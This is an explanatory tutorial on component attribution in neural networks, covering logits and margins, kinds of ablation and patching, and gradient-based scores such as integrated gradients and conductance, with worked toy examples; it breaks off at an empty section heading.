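# Finding the components that decide a neural network's prediction, and using them to repair it

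## Networks, components and three kinds of attribution

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this through many small computations, whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Component attribution means estimating how much each internal part of a trained network contributes to a given output. Researchers use these estimates to explain predictions and to repair networks. If a few parts produce an error, changing those parts may remove the error without retraining the whole network.

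### From an input to a class

A network arranges its computations in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The activation of a part of the network is the number it outputs for a particular input. Activations vary with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

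The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, an image receives the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit, here chicken.

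Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. For this reason, much of the work on attribution measures the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. If the image shows a chicken, the margin is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. If it shows a dog, the margin is 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9.

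A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of several numbers. Each slope is the rate at which some output changes when that number moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the textbook's example, the loss is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. With chicken as the label, the slopes of the loss with respect to the three logits are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A small step against these slopes raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two. The training program works back through the layers to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Attribution methods use the same calculation, but typically to find the slope of a logit or margin with respect to an activation.

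### What counts as a component

A component is any part of a network that the investigator treats as one unit, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. In image networks it is often a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image (or the output of an earlier layer) and computes one number at each position. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives the arithmetic for a filter with two input channels, which are two stacked grids of numbers. The first channel contributes 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37 and the second 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, so the filter outputs 56 at one position. Its outputs over all positions form a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights.

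Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, rely on attention. For each position in the input, such as a word or an image patch, attention computes a weighted average of information from other positions. A transformer layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections of the data. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and applies one more learned projection, as Dive into Deep Learning describes.

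There is no single correct way to divide a network into components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note that a transformer's components could be blocks of heads, single heads or even individual weights. They treated each filter as a component in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and in the larger ResNet-50, which gave 2,306 and 22,720 components respectively. In a vision transformer, they treated each row of a weight matrix as a component, which gave 82,944.

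### The question as a counterfactual

To study how these parts combine to give the output, Shah and colleagues ask a counterfactual question: what would a model's output on an example z be after an ablation of a set of components C′? An ablation overrides those components, for instance by setting their weights to zero. They pose the problem this way because the direct question has a trivial answer, which is true but useless: the parts combine through exactly the computation that the network carries out.

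Suppose the margin on a photograph falls from 1.2 to 0.2 when one filter is switched off. That filter supported the correct class by 1.0, at least under this ablation and with everything else unchanged. Because components interact, its effect could differ if other filters were also off. ResNet-18 has 2,306 filters, so there are 2^2,306 possible sets of filters to switch off, a 695-digit number and far too many to test. Component scores are estimates used in place of those tests. A positive score means that the component supports the class in question.

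### Why a highly active component need not be decisive

A component with a large activation can affect a prediction less than one with a small activation, so ranking components by activation is unreliable, although it would take much less computation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 and connects to every class's logit with a weight of 0.5. It adds 5 to every logit, which changes no probability. Another neuron in the same layer has an activation of only 0.5, but it connects to the cat logit with a weight of 2 and to the chicken logit with a weight of −2, so it shifts the difference between them by 2.

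Real networks show the same gap. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) looked in a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, an image classifier, for a small set of neurons sufficient to recognise one class. They kept the chosen neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured recall, the share of the class's images that the reduced network still recognised. They ranked neurons either by the slope of the class's output with respect to each activation, averaged over images of the class, or by average activation. For chainsaws, the original network's recall was 14%, and the best reduced network reached 71% with slopes and 21% with activations. For pelicans, the original network's recall was 65%, and the best reduced network reached 95% with slopes and 79% with activations.

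The difference was larger for very small sets. Neurons chosen by slope could match the original network with as few as 1% of the layer, whereas neurons chosen by activation needed at least half of it, and at around 1% they recognised nothing in any class tested. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the comparison covered only five classes and Leino and colleagues tuned the number of neurons for the best recall, but the methods ranked in the same order in all five classes.

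Class selectivity can be a misleading measure of a unit's importance. A selective unit has a much higher activation on one class than on the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether networks depend most on such units by ablating them, or switching them off. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage.

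*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed that result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when the experimenters removed units cumulatively. Redundancy would explain the conflict, because if two units carry the same information, switching off either one does little harm. So the correlation is evidence against using selectivity to predict the effect of removing one unit, but weaker evidence about removing groups.

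For language models, the evidence comes largely from sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many are easier to interpret than single neurons. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words its weights correspond to in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those same words. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and found that features rarely scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse.

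One feature in layer 8 was active on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards those words, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

Discarding features with low output scores also improved steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept. Part of that improvement arises because Arad and colleagues used the same word lists to select features and to count successes. But the filter also raised results on AxBench, a benchmark from other researchers, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* supports the general rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) that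 a causal claim about a feature requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. The 2026 paper also reports that a feature's effect can differ between contexts and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

### Features, training data and components

A network might call a dog a chicken because the photograph's background looked like a farmyard, because the training set contained mislabelled dogs, or because a handful of filters pushed up the chicken logit. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the search for these three kinds of explanation feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution. For the same output, feature attribution scores the parts of the input, data attribution scores the training examples, and component attribution scores the network's components.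 A "feature" here is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, not a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

Separate research communities developed the three kinds of attribution, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods nonetheless use the same few techniques. One is to perturb something and observe how the output changes. Another is to compute a gradient, which predicts the effect of a small change without making it. A third is to make many random changes and fit a linear model, a weighted sum whose coefficients serve as the attribution scores.

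| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image with a grey square and run the network again | Leave out an example, retrain, and compare | Override a component and run the network again |
| Gradient | Take the slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Compare the loss gradients of a training example and a test input | Multiply the slope with respect to an activation by the planned change in that activation |
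| Fitted linear model | Include and exclude random parts of the input, then fit | Train on many random subsets of the data, then fit | Ablate many random sets of components, then fit |

The methods in each row have similar strengths and weaknesses across the columns. Changing one pixel, example or filter at a time misses interactions between them. Shapley values address this by averaging the effect of each one over subsets of the others, but the number of subsets grows exponentially. Gradients take little compute, since one or a few passes through the network give slopes for every pixel or activation at once. Repeated runs with different random seeds can give different scores for all three tasks.

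The columns differ in how much computation they require, though. Testing a component by perturbation means running the trained network again, which takes a fraction of a second for an image classifier. Testing a training example the same way means training the network again, which is why so much of data attribution consists of ways to avoid retraining.

Zhang and colleagues report that some researchers prefer to keep the fields separate, arguing that each has benefited from independent development and has its own natural comparisons. Component attribution is compared with pruning (the removal of unneeded parts of a network), and data attribution with methods for selecting training data. Zhang and colleagues also concede that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, fit none of the three techniques. Neither objection seriously weakens the unified view, which Zhang also taught in a tutorial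 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (*Technical Deep Dive 1*, 2025). But the three kinds of attribution don't give interchangeable answers. For example, a map of the pixels that decided a prediction doesn't show which filter to change.

Two methods in the same column can measure different things. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose later training data depend on what they have already learned, and traces most disagreements there to the choice of counterfactual rather than the quality of the estimators. To ask a complete question about data in such a system, a researcher has to specify what to change, what happens to the later data, and which result to measure. Component attribution in a finished network is simpler in one respect, because no training follows the change, but the researcher still has to specify the change and the result.

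### Two meanings of "influence"

The word "influence" causes confusion because it can refer to the effect of training examples rather than neurons. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the influence function from robust statistics into modern machine learning, and uses the word in this sense. Its method estimates how a prediction would change if a given example had been left out of training, by calculating how a tiny increase in that example's weight would change the trained model.

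"Internal influence", by contrast, scores neurons. It is the averaged slope that Leino and colleagues used to choose neurons in VGG16, calculated with the trained weights held fixed. Captum, a widely used software library for attribution, treats the two kinds of influence separately. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* lists Internal Influence under "layer attribution", with other methods that score a layer's neurons, while its *Influential Examples* documents a separate module for training data.

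### A small example network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences between methods easier to see. It has two classes, A and B, and three units with activations a, b and c. Its output f is the class-A margin, the logit of A minus the logit of B:

f = 2·min(1, a + b) − 3c

The term min(1, a + b) is the smaller of 1 and a + b, so units a and b together can add at most 2 to the margin. Unit c subtracts three times its activation from the margin. The network predicts A when f is positive and B when f is negative.

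| | True class | a | b | c | f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | B, wrong |
| Input 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | B, right |

f always measures support for class A, so a negative value means the prediction is wrong on Input 1 and right on Input 2, where the correct class has a margin of +3.

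## Choosing the output, the components, the inputs and the ablation

On Input 1 of the example network, unit c has a score of −3 if the investigator sets it to zero, and 0 if they set it to its average over the two inputs. Both scores are correct. A component score is the network's normal output minus its output after an ablation, so it depends on which output the investigator measures, how they divide the network into components, which inputs they use, and what they put in place of the component's normal value.

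### The output

The output is usually one class's logit, its probability, the loss, the margin, or the difference between the logits of two named classes. The image from the earlier example has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and here we assume it shows a chicken. The table gives all five outputs after switching off each of three imaginary filters.

| | Chicken logit | Chicken probability | Loss | Margin | Chicken minus cat |
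|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters on | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| P off: every logit falls by 1 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Q off: dog logit rises by 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| R off: dog logit falls by 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Switching off P lowers the chicken logit but cannot change the prediction, while switching off Q brings the network close to predicting "dog" without changing the chicken logit. A single logit is therefore a poor choice when classes compete. It suits tasks in which one input can have several labels. For example, Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart in a classifier of chest X-rays.

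Probability and loss both depend on the scores of all classes, but the same change in the margin can change them by different amounts. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 1 to −1 cuts the correct class's probability from 0.73 to 0.27, while a fall from 8 to 6 cuts it only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Probability also changes little when the network is confidently wrong, but the loss still falls from about 6 to about 4 as the margin rises from −6 to −4. An investigator trying to repair such an error can therefore see partial progress in the loss or the margin, but hardly any in the probability.

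The flatness of probability can also hide components that oppose the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had found two heads that push against the right name, "Mary". Measuring the logit difference between the names revealed both heads, but measuring probability revealed only one. Probability revealed both when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences in another way, so the example is weak evidence. But *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives a general reason to expect the problem, which is that an average logit and a below-average one can both become probabilities near zero.

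The margin is convenient for studying errors because its sign shows whether the prediction is correct, but ablation can change which class it compares against. Turning off Q changes the strongest rival from cat to dog. The difference between two named classes' scores keeps the rival fixed but ignores all other classes.

The choice of rival class can change which components rank highest. Leino and colleagues took a photograph that VGG16 labelled "sports car" and looked for the most influential units in one convolutional layer. For the "sports car" output alone, the top two units picked out the car's wheel and side. For the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, the top unit picked out the hard top. Wheels help the network recognise a car but do not distinguish sports cars from convertibles. Leino and colleagues illustrate this with a handful of photographs and do not measure how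 often it happens. Still, someone repairing a confusion between two classes should measure each component's influence on the difference between their outputs.

Investigators often measure accuracy over many inputs, but accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, and it can move in the opposite direction from the true class's probability. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated blocks of MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, and tested the effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Ablating one late attention block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the true class. They therefore also recorded the true class's rank among the 1,000 logits, which does not change when the network only becomes more or less confident.

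### The components

| Unit | Examples of how many there are | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | 12 attention and similar blocks in the smallest MambaVision | Very few tests | Each does many jobs |
| Attention head | 144 in BERT, an early language model | Few tests, separate computations | Often shared between tasks |
| Filter | 2,306 in ResNet-18; 22,720 in ResNet-50 | Produces one feature map, easy to edit | Applies to every position in the image |
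| Weight row | 82,944 in a vision transformer | Exists in the saved model, easy to edit | Many tests |
| Neuron | 229,376 to 350,208 in language models of 2 to 4 billion weights | Fairly specific to a task | Many tests, and varies between inputs |

Testing units separately takes one evaluation per unit, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note for attention heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to run their smallest model over all 50,000 photographs. At that rate, testing 12 blocks would take 24 minutes, and testing 300,000 neurons would take more than a year. Using a single input takes far less time, and grouping units reduces the number of tests. For the language model Phi-2, Shah and colleagues treated each block of ten weight vectors as one component, which kept the count to 55,552.

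In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared coarse and fine units in five language models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. The coarse units were attention heads and MLP blocks, which are the layers of neurons that follow attention. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

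In a typical example, 88.6% of the listed units were also in the task's circuit when the units were coarse, compared with 3.9% when they were neurons. But zeroing a task's own coarse circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. The exception was one task where zeroing the neuron circuit did no harm. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

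So in a repair, switching off a head or a block is likely to damage other abilities, while switching off neurons chosen from one input may do little for the next input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large units and then dividing the important ones. This saves a lot of computation but can miss neurons whose effects cancel. If one neuron adds 2 to the margin and another in the same layer subtracts 2, the layer scores zero.

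### The inputs

A component's score on one photograph measures its effect on that prediction alone. Averaging the scores over a class shows which components the network generally uses for that class, and averaging over the whole dataset shows which ones matter most overall. Opposite effects can cancel in an average. If a filter adds 2 to the margin on half of the chicken photographs and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average score is zero, although every one of those predictions depends on it. Recording the spread of the scores as well as their average reveals such cases.

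A repair needs a target set of inputs whose predictions should change and a reference set whose predictions should not, because a component that causes one error may be essential for other predictions. Shah and colleagues worked on a bird classifier that often failed on waterbirds photographed on land. They used ten such photographs as the target set and ten from the other groups as the reference set.

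Patching also relies on contrasts, usually between two matched inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals the parts that track the language. Neither test will find a component that treats both inputs alike, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

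### The ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common kinds of ablation and introduces a new one, listed last in this table.

| Ablation | What replaces the normal activation |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | Zero |
| Averaging, or mean ablation | The component's average over a reference set of inputs |
| Patching from a random input, or resampling | Its activation on an input drawn at random |
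| Patching from a matched input, or counterfactual ablation | Its activation on an input that differs in one chosen respect |
| Adding noise | The normal activation plus random numbers |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest average loss |

In language models, researchers often add noise to the numbers that represent the input's key words, then test which activations restore the answer.

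*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging and resampling delete only the part of a component's output that varies across the chosen inputs, and keep the part that is constant. The example network illustrates this. On Input 1, f is −1, and the scores for class A are as follows.

| Overridden on Input 1 | Zeroing | Averaging over both inputs | Patching from Input 2 |
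|---|---|---|---|
| c | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b together | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Unit c is 1 on both inputs, so neither averaging nor patching changes it. But setting c to zero raises f to 2 and corrects the mistake. If the planned repair is to zero a component, zeroing is the ablation that measures the repair's effect. Patching instead shows which components account for the difference between two inputs.

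The result of patching also depends on its direction. Copying a's value from Input 2 into Input 1 leaves f unchanged, because b alone keeps min(1, a + b) at 1. Copying a's value from Input 1 into Input 2 raises f from −3 to −1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend treating the two directions as different tests, since breaking a good run reveals components that the behaviour needs, while restoring a bad run reveals components that are enough to bring it back.

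An investigator can override either activations or weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) stresses that patching an activation alters one computation, while changing the weights alters every computation the network performs afterwards. The results can differ even on a single input. In a standard ResNet, a normalisation step follows each filter and adds a constant, so zeroing the filter's weights can leave a feature map filled with a nonzero constant.

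### Why ablation is not removal

An ablated component still passes a value to later layers, and they may never have received that value in training. For example, if a neuron's activation was always between 2 and 3 during training, the next layer never received a zero from it. Part of the damage from zeroing the neuron may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of the neuron's information. Shah and colleagues accept this about their own method, whose scores predict the effect of zeroing components, not how a network built without them would behave.

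Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading replacement values "spoofing". Optimal ablation, their attempt to reduce spoofing, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. Since a constant carries no information about the input, any extra damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must be spoofing.

The loss here is how far an ablation moves GPT-2 small from its own normal predictions on the "John and Mary" task. For the median head or block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under averaging. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by construction, so the informative result is the size of the gap. On this task, most of the loss from zeroing, resampling or averaging a typical component is not due to missing information.

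Zhang and Nanda found that noise made one head appear to work against the correct name, although earlier research had shown that the head helps. The head normally attends to the repeated name, but under noise it mostly stopped doing so. They recommend swapping in a similar word instead, so that the model still gets an ordinary sentence.

Kousar and Zia devised a control for the same problem. Averaging a block's output changes each channel by some amount. They shuffled these amounts across the channels and added them to the normal output. This disturbed the network by the same amount in the same place, but the disturbance was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision, averaging a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, the two drops differed by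 up to 8.75 points in a single layer.

The MambaVision result means that ranking its blocks by lost accuracy largely ranks how fragile the network is at each position. The blocks may still compute something useful, because damage that small leaves little room for a difference, and the share of the damage that depended on content was about as large as in Swin-T, another image transformer.

### Experiments that compare ablations

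Some comparisons find close agreement between ablation methods. Shah and colleagues recomputed their scores for a ResNet-18 by halving activations instead of zeroing them. The two sets of scores were similar, and the scores from halving predicted the effects of zeroing. This is a weak test, because halving moves each activation in the same direction as zeroing, only less far. Li and Subramani ran a stronger test by repeating their main experiments with averaging instead of zeroing. The drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons, and their conclusions held.

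In other comparisons, the result depends entirely on the ablation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones barely changed it. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average over such questions, also had almost no effect. The neurons behaved like unit c: their typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12. The margin depends on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about a particular country, even though the zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that they help to retrieve the capital.

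Small effects are especially sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them, which looked like specialisation. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, was not significant in any model under averaging, and disappeared under zeroing.

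No single ablation method always does the least damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing components did so much damage that the reduced model had to keep more of them than when they were replaced with their averages. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, zeroing feature maps did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages. This is probably because many image networks turn negative values into zeros, so later layers often receive zeros as input.

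Patching in real activations can also do more damage than averaging. In MambaVision, resampling did significantly more damage than averaging in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia point out that two random activations are typically about √2 times as far apart as one activation is from the average. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), patching from a matched input did more damage than zeroing or averaging, because the new values push the model towards a wrong answer.

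Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these differences on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single detail. For a neuron that distinguishes the two, they define the dose of an ablation as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the original statement and its partner, and Δ is the neuron's activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the signal about truth, and −1 replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on the partner statement.

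Suppose the activations are 3 on the original and 1 on the partner. Then m is 2, Δ is −2, and zeroing gives a dose of −2, well past a full swap. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, zeroing gives a dose of −10. The same ablation is five times as strong on the second pair, although the neuron distinguishes those statements less. Comparing zeroing scores across inputs therefore partly compares doses. Averaging had a dose near zero overall in the four models, but not on every pair. Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly on true and false statements and also tested the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, but the formula can be calculated for any component whose activation differs between two matched inputs.

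### A specification to fill in

The example describes an imaginary ResNet-50 that calls some dogs chickens.

| Choice | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact quantity, and any rival class | Dog logit minus chicken logit |
| Components | The unit, and how many there are | 22,720 convolution filters |
| Inputs | Target set and reference set, or matched pairs | 20 dogs called chickens; 50 random photographs that the network gets right |
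| Ablation | The replacement value, any data used to compute it, and whether it acts on weights or activations | Set each filter's weights to zero, one filter at a time |
| Sign | What a positive score means | Output before minus output after, so positive filters support "dog" |
| Check | A second ablation and a control | Repeat for the 20 most negative filters with averaging, and with a shuffled change of the same size |

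## Estimating a component's influence from gradients

Zeroing each of the 22,720 filters in that ResNet-50 separately takes 22,720 runs of the network for every photograph. Gradients can replace most of those runs, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the output with respect to every activation. But a slope reliably predicts only the effect of a small change, and ablation usually changes an activation by a large amount. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how close to linearly the output changes between a component's normal activation and its replacement.

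### Slope times change in activation

Let y be a component's activation and y′ the value that replaces it. If the output f followed a straight line between the two, the component score, f(y) − f(y′), would equal

(y − y′) × ∂f/∂y

where ∂f/∂y is the slope of f with respect to y on the unaltered input. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. When the replacement is zero, it becomes gradient times activation. A feature map or an attention head outputs many numbers, so the investigator computes the product for each number and adds the products up.

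If the replacement value is zero, one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Patching from a matched input takes a second forward pass to compute the replacement values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) states that scoring every connection between a language model's components also takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

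On Input 1 of the example network, a, b and c all have activation 1. Because a + b is 2, above the cap of 1, a slight change in either a or b leaves min(1, a + b) at 1. This term is saturated, so the slopes for a and b are zero, while the slope for c is −3. Gradient times activation therefore gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and −3, the same scores as zeroing the units one at a time. But these scores sum to −3 although f is −1, and they don't show that zeroing a and b together would lower f by 2.

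The estimate can also be wrong about a single unit. If b were 0.5, a + b would be 1.5 and the slope for a would still be zero, yet zeroing a would lower f by 1.

### Averaging slopes over chosen inputs

One remedy is to measure the slope in more than one place. Internal influence, the measure that Leino and colleagues used on VGG16, does this for a set of inputs P:

influence of y = average of ∂f/∂y over the inputs in P

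P can be one photograph, all photographs of a class, or a series of images that fades from black to the photograph. Each input requires one forward pass and one backward pass. Averaged over Inputs 1 and 2, the influences of a, b and c are 1, 1 and −3, because on Input 2 the sum a + b is zero and the slopes for a and b are both 2.

Leino and colleagues derived the formula from five axioms. Three of them settle the case of an input such as a pixel:

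- If f is a weighted sum, an input's influence is its weight.
- If two functions have the same slope for an input everywhere in P, that input has the same influence on both.
- The influence over a mixture of sets is the same mixture of the influences over each set.

At any single point, a weighted sum with the same slope can replace f without changing the influence, so the influence there must be the slope. For a mix of points, the influence is the average of their slopes. Two further axioms extend the result to internal units. A unit's influence must not depend on how the investigator splits the network into an earlier and a later part, and a unit that exactly reproduces an input must have that input's influence.

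Leino and colleagues used this measure to build the reduced VGG16 networks described earlier, which they called "experts". Each expert kept the neurons with the most positive and most negative influence on the class. The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer.

In another test, they switched off neurons in order of influence. The output for the class fell almost as fast when they ranked neurons by their average influence over the class as when they ranked them separately for each photograph. So in that layer, a list of neurons made from some photographs of a class should also work for other photographs of that class. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this doesn't hold for neurons in language models.

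### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score pixels, averages slopes along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice the investigator replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

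The same calculation works on a layer's activations. On Input 1, a, b and c rise together from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, a + b is below 1 and the slopes for a and b are both 2. In the second half, both slopes are 0. Each slope therefore averages 1 over the path, so a and b each score 1. c scores −3, and the three scores sum to the margin of −1.

A network's activations do not usually rise in step as an image brightens. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, handle this with conductance, which they describe as the flow of integrated gradients' attribution through a hidden unit:

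conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

At each step along the path from baseline to input, conductance multiplies the small change in y by the slope of f with respect to y, then adds up the products. Suppose all three units are zero for a black image, and a reaches 1 before b starts to rise. Then a alone raises min(1, a + b) to its maximum of 1, so a gets a conductance of 2 and b gets 0. The total for the layer is still −1, but the split between a and b now depends on which became active first.

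| Method | Passes to score a whole layer | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Attribution patching from Input 2 | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal influence over both inputs | 1 forward, 1 backward per input | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 forward, 1 backward per step | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Conductance, if a rises before b | 1 forward, 1 backward per step | 2 | 0 | −3 |

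The count for conductance holds if the investigator reads the change in y directly from one step to the next. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead computed the formula with extra gradient operations, which were slow enough to limit their main test to 100 images.

Proponents of conductance object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes y = −x and the output is y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1, but the internal influence is +1 because raising y would raise the output. Conductance gives −1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, and that sensitivities need not add up to the output. The disagreement goes back to the axiom about weighted sums. For such a sum, internal influence gives the weight, while conductance gives the weight times the change in activation. Someone deciding which component to switch off needs the second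 quantity, because switching a component off removes its whole activation.

### Tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four scores on Inception, an image classifier, and on a network that classifies reviews by sentiment. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a score ranked highest, switched each one off, and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the predicted class's logit. They ran a similar test on 100 sentences. They also used each score to pick filters for telling apart a group of five kinds of object, trained a linear classifier on those filters, and averaged its accuracy over four such groups.

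| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentences | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation best predicted the effect of ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this advantage an artefact, because switching off one filter is close to taking a gradient. But that similarity is useful when the planned repair will switch off single filters. Conductance did best on the accuracy test, but that test measures whether a filter carries information about a class, not whether the network uses it.

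In a third test, which is closer to repair, switching off filters in order of conductance changed Inception's prediction after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no such figure for gradient times activation, so the test doesn't show whether conductance justifies its extra passes. Shah and colleagues found that gradient scores were inaccurate at predicting the effect of ablating many components at once.

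### Where the straight line fails in transformers

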